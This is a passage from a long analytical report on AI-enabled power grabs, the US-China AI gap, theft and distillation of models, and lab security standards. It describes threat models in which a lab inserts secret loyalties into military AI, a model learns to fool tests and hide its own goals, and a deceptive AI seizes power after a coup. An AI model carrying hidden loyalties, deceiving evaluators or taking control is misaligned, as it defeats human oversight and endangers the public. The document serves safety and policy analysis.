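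Spanish technology helped, and Wilson (2024), in *Cultures in Contact*, notes that the noise and smoke of the guns had a psychological effect. Despite their guns, the Spaniards lost half their men and thousands of their allies, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, when Aztec warriors caught them trying to leave the capital at night in June 1520. Smallpox then struck the city and killed the new Aztec ruler. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* makes the strong claim that disease left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves.

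Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used the same three conquests four years before Aschenbrenner. After readers objected, he added a warning that such conquests might only be possible in a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best evidence is the Portuguese commander Afonso, who succeeded in the Indian Ocean without the help of plague or civil war, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. But Afonso only wanted to hold strategic ports, not to rule the empires behind them.

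The history supports Aschenbrenner's claims about diplomacy much better than his claims about technology. A small group with a modest advantage can exploit a divided society, and Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The group would still need a great many human allies, and those allies would have reason to hesitate. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the peoples who had helped them, and Forethought warns that a ruler with enough AI could replace even the closest supporters.

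*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that the Aztecs would have defeated Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, although they had little chance of holding out against European colonisation for long. Similarly, a government might defeat the first group that tried to seize power with AI and still be in danger from the next.

### The army still has the tanks

A company with superintelligence would own data centres, patents and perhaps some security guards. The government would still have an army, and it could arrest the chief executive and cut off the electricity. Intelligence alone would not protect the company from military force. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that even "wonder-weapons" would not remove the difficulty of turning force into political control.

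This objection applies mostly to a company, since a president already commands the tanks and mainly needs the crews to obey. There are several replies to it in the company's case.

An AI company might have time to prepare to seize power before the government understood the danger. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Leopold Aschenbrenner that a lab might use its AI only to improve AI, so that outsiders saw nothing unusual until it was too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, thinks a lab would have good reason to do this if it feared the government would take it over. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company spends its vast profits on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the robots build an army of tiny drones.

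Even a small economy can make drones in large numbers. Ukraine makes eight million a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, according to Small Wars Journal. At that rate, it could make 100,000 in less than five days. But Ukraine's factories work for its government, while a private company plotting a coup would have to arm its drones and train them for combat without a supplier, inspector or employee noticing. Forethought thinks automated factories could make such secrecy possible, but until robots can run them unaided, the company would need workers who might reveal the plan.

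Hacking could let the company use the state's weapons instead of building its own. This works best against an army of robots, especially if the robots run the same software and so have the same weaknesses. A hacker might cut off the radio in a tank with a human crew but could not make the crew change sides.

The company could try to persuade the crew instead, and Singh's theory suggests how. Forethought imagines officers who all rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells every officer at once that the coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. That would be a more convincing version of the radio broadcast. AI could also fake or block the kind of phone call that helped to save Turkey's president. But officers who know that AI can fake anything may stop trusting all messages, including those the plotters need them to believe.

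Evidence that AI can persuade people is growing, but it comes from tasks much easier than talking a general into treason. Davidson recalls an experiment on Reddit in which AI-written arguments to strangers ranked near the top for persuasiveness. Davidson expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because it gets no quick, reliable feedback on whether a political plan has worked.

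Military automation is the most serious reply, because it would put AI in control of weapons such as tanks. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup, which he attributes to soldiers operating the weapons and several companies supplying them. Autonomous weapons would remove the soldiers, and a single dominant AI lab could end up designing everything. Even then, Davidson sees large obstacles. An automated army would contain hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment, and a lab would need a hidden way to control enough of them. Military reviewers already looking for Chinese sabotage might find it. He accepts that the task might be impossible.

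Rival companies might also intervene. When Patel raised this, Aschenbrenner doubted that there would be close rivals. If there were two or three, he said, the country would have an arms race at home like the one he fears with China.

A company would struggle to defeat an army of people, but its chances would improve as the army automated. A president's chances of seizing power would also improve, and a president would not need hacking or secrecy.

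### Who would rule afterwards?

Filan gives a hopeful reason why AI companies might not attempt coups. If a lab can create AI with a secret loyalty, its leaders should worry that the AI also has hidden goals of its own. A chief executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance that the AI would end up controlling the country.

Davidson is only partly convinced. He thinks a large research effort could teach an AI to fool known tests much more easily than an AI could work out by itself how to fool tests it has never seen. Secret loyalties should therefore become possible before AI can reliably hide its own aims, and a lab might trust its private tests. But he agrees that plotters would probably have to push their AI into the army faster than they otherwise would, and that a lab worried about losing control would hesitate.

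Plotters might also go ahead with a coup because they wrongly trusted a deceptive AI. Forethought expects that such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. The plotters would be unusually badly placed to prevent this, since they would have removed the soldiers and officials who could have helped them switch the AI off. A leader who feared this might keep some human forces, but that would restore the risk of mutiny.

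If the AI did stay loyal, the new regime could be extremely stable. Situational Awareness describes AI that assesses every citizen for signs of dissent and uses near-perfect lie detectors. Strikes would put little pressure on the government once machines did the work, so the kind of discontent that ended military rule in Ghana might achieve nothing. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at particular risk because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

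Aschenbrenner and Forethought both think such rule could last indefinitely. A machine police force would remove the usual domestic threats, but the regime would still have to survive the ruler's death, software failures and foreign enemies. Forethought says AI could keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler dies. Foreign enemies are harder to rule out, since nuclear powers may well keep their deterrents. A regime that is very hard to overthrow from within therefore might not be permanent.

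### What could prevent it?

In April 2025, Forethought proposed that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, secret loyalties or attempts to get round a lab's security. It also proposed putting similar limits in contracts with governments, though the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may reject a supplier's conditions. AI may fail to recognise a plot, because a single request for legal advice or a list of software weaknesses looks innocent, so labs would need to keep records and look for patterns across many conversations.

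Independent auditors should check models for secret loyalties. Labs should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone can check whether the weights have changed. These measures have to apply to the chief executive as well as junior staff. Forethought recommends that a test team try to steal an unrestricted model or insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions.

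Armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers. Having several arms manufacturers is not enough if they all use one lab's AI to design their weapons. Even with independent suppliers, Davidson tells Filan, a coup could succeed with 10 per cent of the military AI if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. With three equal suppliers, one corrupt lab would control a third of the military AI, so the other systems, or human forces, would have to be ready to resist.

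Sharing access would stop a few people from having the best AI to themselves. Forethought proposes sharing strategic advice widely, including with opposition parties, giving hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and putting weapons research under several government bodies. More sharing gives spies and terrorists more chances to steal, but the secrecy that keeps them out could also help people plotting to seize the government.

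The most direct safeguard is military AI that obeys the law instead of a person. Aschenbrenner told Patel that designers could program AI to follow the constitution, just as generals must refuse unlawful orders. Mowshowitz says this would not work, but does not explain why. One difficulty is that the law can be unclear in the situations that matter. Davidson thinks the American constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but its framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and he isn't confident that its text forbids an army of robots loyal to the president.

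Simpler rules would leave less to the AI's judgment. Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons could be barred from ever firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any rebellion. Large operations could require approval from several officers, and courts could have a veto. Each weapon could have a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation, although whoever controlled all the switches could disarm the country.

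A determined leader could try to remove any of these protections. Forethought replies that a president acting alone cannot rewrite a supplier's contract, and that many people would seize power only if they did not have to create the opportunity themselves. *Liberty by Design* argues that new laws will be too weak against a government with superintelligence unless parliaments and courts have their own AI to help enforce them. Parliaments and courts would need that AI before the army automated, while soldiers could still refuse orders.

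## How far behind is China, and how much of the gap can theft close?

Much of the case for locking down AI labs depends on China, although a coup at home could happen without a foreign rival. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that American companies had a lead worth protecting and that China could erase it by stealing. Since then, government testers have begun to measure the gap, and prosecutors, companies and intelligence agencies have disclosed several cases of theft and copying.

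### The size of the gap

Testers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between the release of an American model and a Chinese one that performs equally well. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag had ranged from four to 14 months, and no Chinese model had ever held the top score.

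Later measurements mostly put the gap at four to eight months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre for AI, put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) then tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found it similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. In hacking, it matched an Anthropic model four months older. CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI, also found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 in hacking. In 2025 it had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

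Some commentators prefer percentages, which make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg's analysts put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent. But a percentage gap in test scores is hard to convert into time, because once the best models all do well on a test, the last few points can take months of work.

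China's apparent lag in AI depends heavily on the choice of test. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July 2026 and beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best American models did so about 20 times.

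Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, soon did much better. In September an American developer reported that it could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded from this that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The committee is right about the danger, since anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, but it has less support for the idea that the lead has collapsed. Five months is not much less than six, and in October Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, still found the best open-weight model six to seven months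 behind in hacking.

The gap may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that new American restrictions could widen it to nine months. No test has confirmed this forecast yet.

Two biases probably make China look closer than it is. American companies keep their strongest models for internal use, so comparisons of released models miss them. Any lab can also train its models towards well-known tests, and models trained this way do worse on unfamiliar questions. CAISI partly avoids this by including tests with unpublished questions, which may be one reason its estimate of DeepSeek's lag is relatively high.

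### Chips, electricity and people

Aschenbrenner was right that China could build power stations quickly. In 2024, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, about a third of total US capacity.

He was too optimistic about China's chips. Bogaart and colleagues calculate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

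Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer of them than the American company Nvidia, and each is less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies these two differences and expects Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese factories are learning to make this memory, but by 2028 the processors' weakness will matter more than the memory shortage. The full Epoch AI report estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make for it that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

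Electricity can't make up for this. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has room for up to 286 megawatts of AI equipment. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that the Horinger site has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

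China is strong in AI talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 18 per cent in the United States. More of them worked in America than in China, but America keeps that advantage only if they want to stay. A lock-down that drove Chinese-born researchers out of American labs would send some of the most valuable know-how to China without any espionage.

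### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target is AI, because the largest models can't be trained without chips. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors, and a frontier model in 2030 may need millions.

US policy on chip exports to China has changed repeatedly since 2025. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It allowed them again in the summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, partly to help Huawei. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to China, this time for 25 per cent of the revenue.

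The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Defenders answer that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers.

Chinese companies also get around the controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Companies can instead rent chips in foreign data centres. This gives China the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and could give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) on the Russian trade site ServerNews, which cites the *South China Morning Post*.

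In November 2026 the US government and the AI companies moved against smuggling, foreign rentals and the copying of American models. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, links this to an American lead that has grown to nine months, from three to six. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group says the government could bargain over the controls or enforce them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely.

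### Why a short lag could matter more later

At today's pace, a seven-month lead is modest, roughly the time between one flagship model and the next. The same lead would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. If progress ran ten times faster, seven months would bring as much progress as 70 months, or almost six years, at today's rate.

| Speed of progress | A four-month lag equals | A seven-month lag equals |
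|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2 times faster | 8 months | 1.2 years |
| 5 times faster | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times faster | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |

The gap would not stay that wide if the explosion ended. Suppose progress runs ten times faster for one year, then returns to normal, and China follows the same path seven months later. At the end of that year, the United States is ahead by almost six years of normal progress. Seven months later, China has finished its own explosion and is again only seven months behind. The leader has to use its great superiority quickly, but weapons take time to build.

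China could fall further behind during an intelligence explosion, even though it has kept pace reasonably well while humans have done the research. Once AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips available to run them. A country with a tenth of the computing power could run roughly a tenth as many automated researchers of the same quality.

### Why leads shrink

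Many people doubt that anyone can stay far ahead in AI. Researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods, and once one company succeeds, its rivals know which approach is worth trying. In September 2024, OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published much of the method. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the American lead "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press story *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

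Followers also save money because they can skip the leader's failed experiments. This helps explain how Chinese labs have stayed within months of companies that spend ten times as much.

Chinese companies are good at following, but that doesn't show they can overtake, and no Chinese model has yet taken the lead on Epoch AI's index. Knowledge spreads partly because companies sell their models to the public. During an intelligence explosion, a lab might keep its best models to itself and publish nothing. Chinese companies would then have fewer results to study and no model answers to copy, so spying would become more valuable to them.

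### What a thief gains

"Stealing AI" can mean copying the weights, learning the methods or training on a model's answers. Each gives the taker something different.

| What China takes | What it gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, which it can run at once and without safeguards | The methods for building a better one, and enough chips to run many copies |
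| Algorithmic insights | The ability to train better models of its own, including future ones | Chips for training, and the experience that nobody wrote down |
| Answers, through distillation | Cheap training data in the areas it asks about | The original model, the methods behind it, and anything the model refuses to do |

Stolen weights would give China the largest immediate gain, but in normal times they would soon be outdated. If China is seven months behind, a model stolen in December 2026 would give it abilities it would probably reach by itself around July 2027. China could also question the stolen model without limit and use its answers to train other models.

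The theft would matter far more if the model could automate AI research. Suppose China stole such a model on the day American progress became ten times faster, but had only enough chips to make its own progress five times faster. After seven months, the United States would have made 70 months of progress and China 35. China would then be about three years behind because of its chip shortage, instead of almost six years behind without the theft.

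Algorithmic insights last longer. Aschenbrenner estimated that the best American insights are worth at least ten times more computing power. If he is right, a thief who took them all could offset a tenfold shortage of chips and train a model as good as the current American models. But the Americans would have the same insights and ten times the chips, so they should be able to move ahead again.

In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four more years to test a copy, largely because they had to find uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium. Chips are a similar constraint in AI, but a thief who steals a model's weights already has a working model and needs far fewer chips to run it than to train one.

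Distillation is the weakest of the three. A company sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This works best when the answers include the reasoning. The company's own model must already be capable, and it can learn only from what the other model reveals, so it gets nothing from models that a lab keeps private.

### The public record of theft

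The clearest case of spying is that of Linwei (Leon) Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his private account. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. To avoid detection, he pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files before uploading it. Meanwhile, he was founding an AI company in China, and he applied to a Shanghai talent programme, promising to help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard.

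In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding took algorithmic and engineering knowledge, not model weights. This knowledge is useful to a country with weak chips, which particularly needs to connect large numbers of them efficiently. The case also shows that one employee with ordinary access could copy such material for about a year.

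In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out from *The New York Times* more than a year later.

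Anthropic had at least three lapses in the spring of 2026. In March it accidentally exposed a draft blog post about its forthcoming Mythos model, according to Fortune (2026). Days later it exposed about 500,000 lines of source code from its coding tool, but no model weights. In April a small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. The group could use the model but is not known to have copied it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report that the group got in through an outside supplier's systems. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that a leak was therefore almost inevitable.

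No public evidence shows that any state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI kept a much smaller breach quiet for over a year, and a spy agency that had copied a model would have good reason to hide it. But China's best models have stayed months behind and show no sudden jump to the American level. If Beijing has stolen a frontier model, it has not used the model in any product that outsiders can test.

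Former officials expect China to try to steal from American AI labs. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that frontier AI companies would now be an obvious target for China's Ministry of State Security. H. R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said that American efforts against foreign spies had fallen far behind the threat, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, criticised the looser chip controls and called for a crackdown on smuggling. The witnesses described China's aims and its past thefts in other fields, such as data on military aircraft, but did not reveal a new theft from an AI lab.

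### Copying through distillation

Distillation has a much longer public record. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In April the White House alleged that China was running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, and two House committees opened an investigation, as MeriTalk reported.

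The most detailed official accusation came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew.

The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. When one route was blocked, their software automatically switched to another. The agencies recommend that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, to make the stolen data less useful.

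The companies sent questions to a commercial service, often through false accounts, and kept the answers. This breached the terms of use, but it is different from breaking into a lab. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique in AI research, and American labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

China's government denies that its companies owe their progress to theft. It says it protects intellectual property, and accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back a competitor. China Daily credits DeepSeek and a growing number of other Chinese developers with narrowing the gap.

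### How much does distillation explain?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. The House Homeland Security Committee takes a similar view, but some of the details suggest that distillation plays a smaller role.

DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, doubted that so few could have made much difference to DeepSeek's next model. Even billions of tokens would be a small amount compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Ten billion would be less than 0.1% of that total.

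But even a small number of carefully chosen examples can have a large effect at the end of training. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own R1 model, and they became far better at mathematics. A few million good answers from the best American models could therefore be very useful, even if they could not replace the rest of the training.

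The advisory also lists 12 American models from which DeepSeek took data to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on that list existed. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. But the original R1, which first convinced many Americans that China had nearly caught up, could not have learned from those Claude, Gemini or Grok models.

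The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had at most about six weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, which is enough time to refine an existing model but hardly enough to build a new one.

Kimi K3's uneven abilities are better evidence of copying. The Decoder argues that the model's poor hacking results support the accusation. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn much more about building websites than about breaking into them. But a model would show the same pattern if its developer cared more about websites.

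Distillation probably saves Chinese companies months of work and a good deal of money. The strict measures of November 2026 are a natural test of how much. If the agencies are right that distillation is central to Chinese progress, that progress should slow noticeably in 2027. However, tighter chip controls were introduced at the same time, so the cause of any slowdown will be hard to isolate.

This does little to support the argument that labs need the security of a missile base, because guards and isolated buildings cannot stop customers from distilling a model by asking it questions. A lab can prevent distillation by watching its accounts more closely or by keeping its best models off the market.

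### Is Beijing trying to build superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner assumes that China will race for superintelligence once its leaders understand what is at stake, but the country's official plans have other priorities. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, with a target of 90 per cent adoption in key areas by 2030. It does not set a date for human-level AI or treat it as a weapon that a country must build before its rivals.

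China's open-weight models are consistent with this, since a government that expected its best AI to defeat every rival army would be unlikely to let its companies give the weights away. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the releases as a commercial strategy to spread cheap Chinese models around the world until other countries depend on them. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks this strategy could succeed, and that the United States, which has bet on the most advanced models, may be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

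Some Chinese companies do aim to build artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes it as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would suggest it has begun to see them as strategic assets.

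China's shortage of chips makes it hard to infer Beijing's intentions from its behaviour. A country without the chips for the largest training runs would concentrate on cheap, efficient models whether or not it wanted superintelligence. China's leaders could also change their minds quickly, perhaps after a breakthrough in an American lab or because Washington had started to guard its labs like nuclear weapons plants.

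## What would it take to protect a lab from a hostile state?

The usual standard for judging a lab's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American non-profit research organisation. It covers how a lab could stop a thief from copying its best model, and draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and government specialists. The report defines five classes of attacker and a Security Level to match each.

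| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation, at most | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, access controls, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights that stay on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Very few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
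| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Networks with no outside connection, shielded buildings, vetting modelled on government clearances |

Each level includes everything in the lower levels. The additions in the last row come from the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026).

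RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most routine state operations. It is less confident about SL5, the highest level, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" the most determined ones. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 routine operations a year, but only a handful of the largest kind. SL4 might therefore be enough until a state makes the lab a top priority. A state has good reason to do that, because frontier data centres hold the weights, algorithms and training data in one place, as the think tank FAI points out in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026).

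RAND's researchers found 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. Many are familiar, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software and bribed employees. Others include armed break-ins and reading the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Some of the tools are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned most defences to the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack that the defence is meant to stop. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but within reach of states. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about spying methods that few people have seen used. RAND suspects its scores understate the threat, because many of the national-security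 specialists said most major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The main defences

A lab can start by having less to guard. If it keeps the weights on only a few servers, its security team can watch every copy. At SL3 the lab also gives fewer people access, and they use the model through software that doesn't let them read out the whole file. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". An attacker with enough time will find a flaw in any large system, so a smaller one is safer.

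An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet, so attackers abroad can't break into it remotely. To steal data from it, they have to get malicious software across the gap, perhaps on a USB stick, and then get terabytes of data back out. States have managed the first step, most famously in the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but sabotage doesn't require the second.

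Confidential computing protects a model while it is running. An ordinary computer decrypts data before working on it, so anyone who controls the machine can read the data. With confidential computing, the model stays encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, so a hacker who took over the rest of the server couldn't read it. This requires, among other guarantees, hardware that walls off the memory and cryptographic proof of which program is running, according to a joint paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The model's owner can check that proof before releasing the decryption key.

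Current chips do not offer all of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and that chipmakers do not promise their chips will withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also run a series of permitted operations that are each harmless alone but together leak the model.

None of these barriers stops an employee who is allowed through. Vetting lowers the chance that a lab hires a spy or someone a spy agency could easily blackmail. Two-person approval prevents a disloyal employee from acting alone. If one in 100 of the people who handle the weights worked for a foreign state and the lab paired them at random, only about one pair in 10,000 would be two spies. A spy agency would try to recruit people who already worked together, so it helps to rotate the pairs.

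Finally, a lab has to check the hardware it buys, because a chip with a secret back door could let an attacker bypass every other defence. Staff can X-ray samples, test them and trace where the parts came from. Thiergart and colleagues want data that travels between buildings to be encrypted twice, using devices from different manufacturers, so that an attacker who had compromised one manufacturer would still have to break the other's encryption.

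### How long does it take to steal a model?

Limits on outgoing data work because model weight files are so large. A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed gives the time a thief needs to send it out. By comparison, a page of text with about 3,000 characters contains only 24,000 bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Weights file of 2 terabytes | One page of text |
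|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | Instant |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 0.24 seconds |

A thief could copy the model overnight at one gigabit per second, but the theft would take six months at one megabit per second, giving the lab that long to notice. Since Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, China's own labs might be close to matching the stolen model by the time the transfer finished.

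A thief could copy the file out faster by storing each number in it less precisely. Cutting the file to a quarter of its size would reduce 185 days to 46, though the stolen copy would work somewhat less well. The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving the building by all routes, and it would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

The limit should be built into the hardware, so that a hacker who controls the software cannot lift it. It then works even if nobody detects the theft, but it also slows legitimate traffic. One megabit per second is enough for roughly 30,000 tokens per second, and a company with hundreds of millions of customers needs far more. A lab that used its best model only for research could manage with much less, because most of the model's work could stay inside the building. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning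 from its answers before sending them out. They have not yet decided how low the limit should be.

A page explaining a new training method would take less than a second to send under any of these limits. Someone who read it could also memorise it and walk out.

### Protecting know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the harder problem of protecting a lab's methods. It keeps the five classes of attacker and adds five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A lab can choose different levels for its weights and its methods, such as SL4 for the weights and only ISL2 for the methods.

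Their list has 44 attack vectors, six of them new. A spy could question a former employee, read a screen over someone's shoulder, or get a researcher to reveal a secret in friendly conversation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, rests on an idea so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The 20 experts consulted for the study consistently ranked human sources as the greatest threat. They worried about careless employees as well as spies, since researchers like to discuss their work and conferences encourage them to. They also thought amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These are the judgments of a small panel, and three of its members specialised in human spying. The Google engineer who spent about a year copying confidential files is an example that supports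 the concern about insiders.

AI tools create another risk. A coding assistant that can read a lab's entire codebase might show one team's secrets to another.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up secrets so that no single person knows them all. It becomes stricter at each level:

- At ISL2, researchers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it.
- At ISL3, the lab sets up formal compartments with code words, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements.
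- At ISL4, encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, so even an administrator in one cannot read the files in another.
- At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

A spy who got a job at an ISL4 lab should be able to steal the secrets of only one compartment. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so dividing the lab this way could stop them from noticing that one team had solved another's problem.

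Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about this. He thinks perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. He also points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their strategies secret although an employee could explain the essentials to a competitor in an hour. These firms show that a private company can keep such secrets from commercial rivals, but few of them have had to protect their secrets from an intelligence service that made stealing them its top priority.

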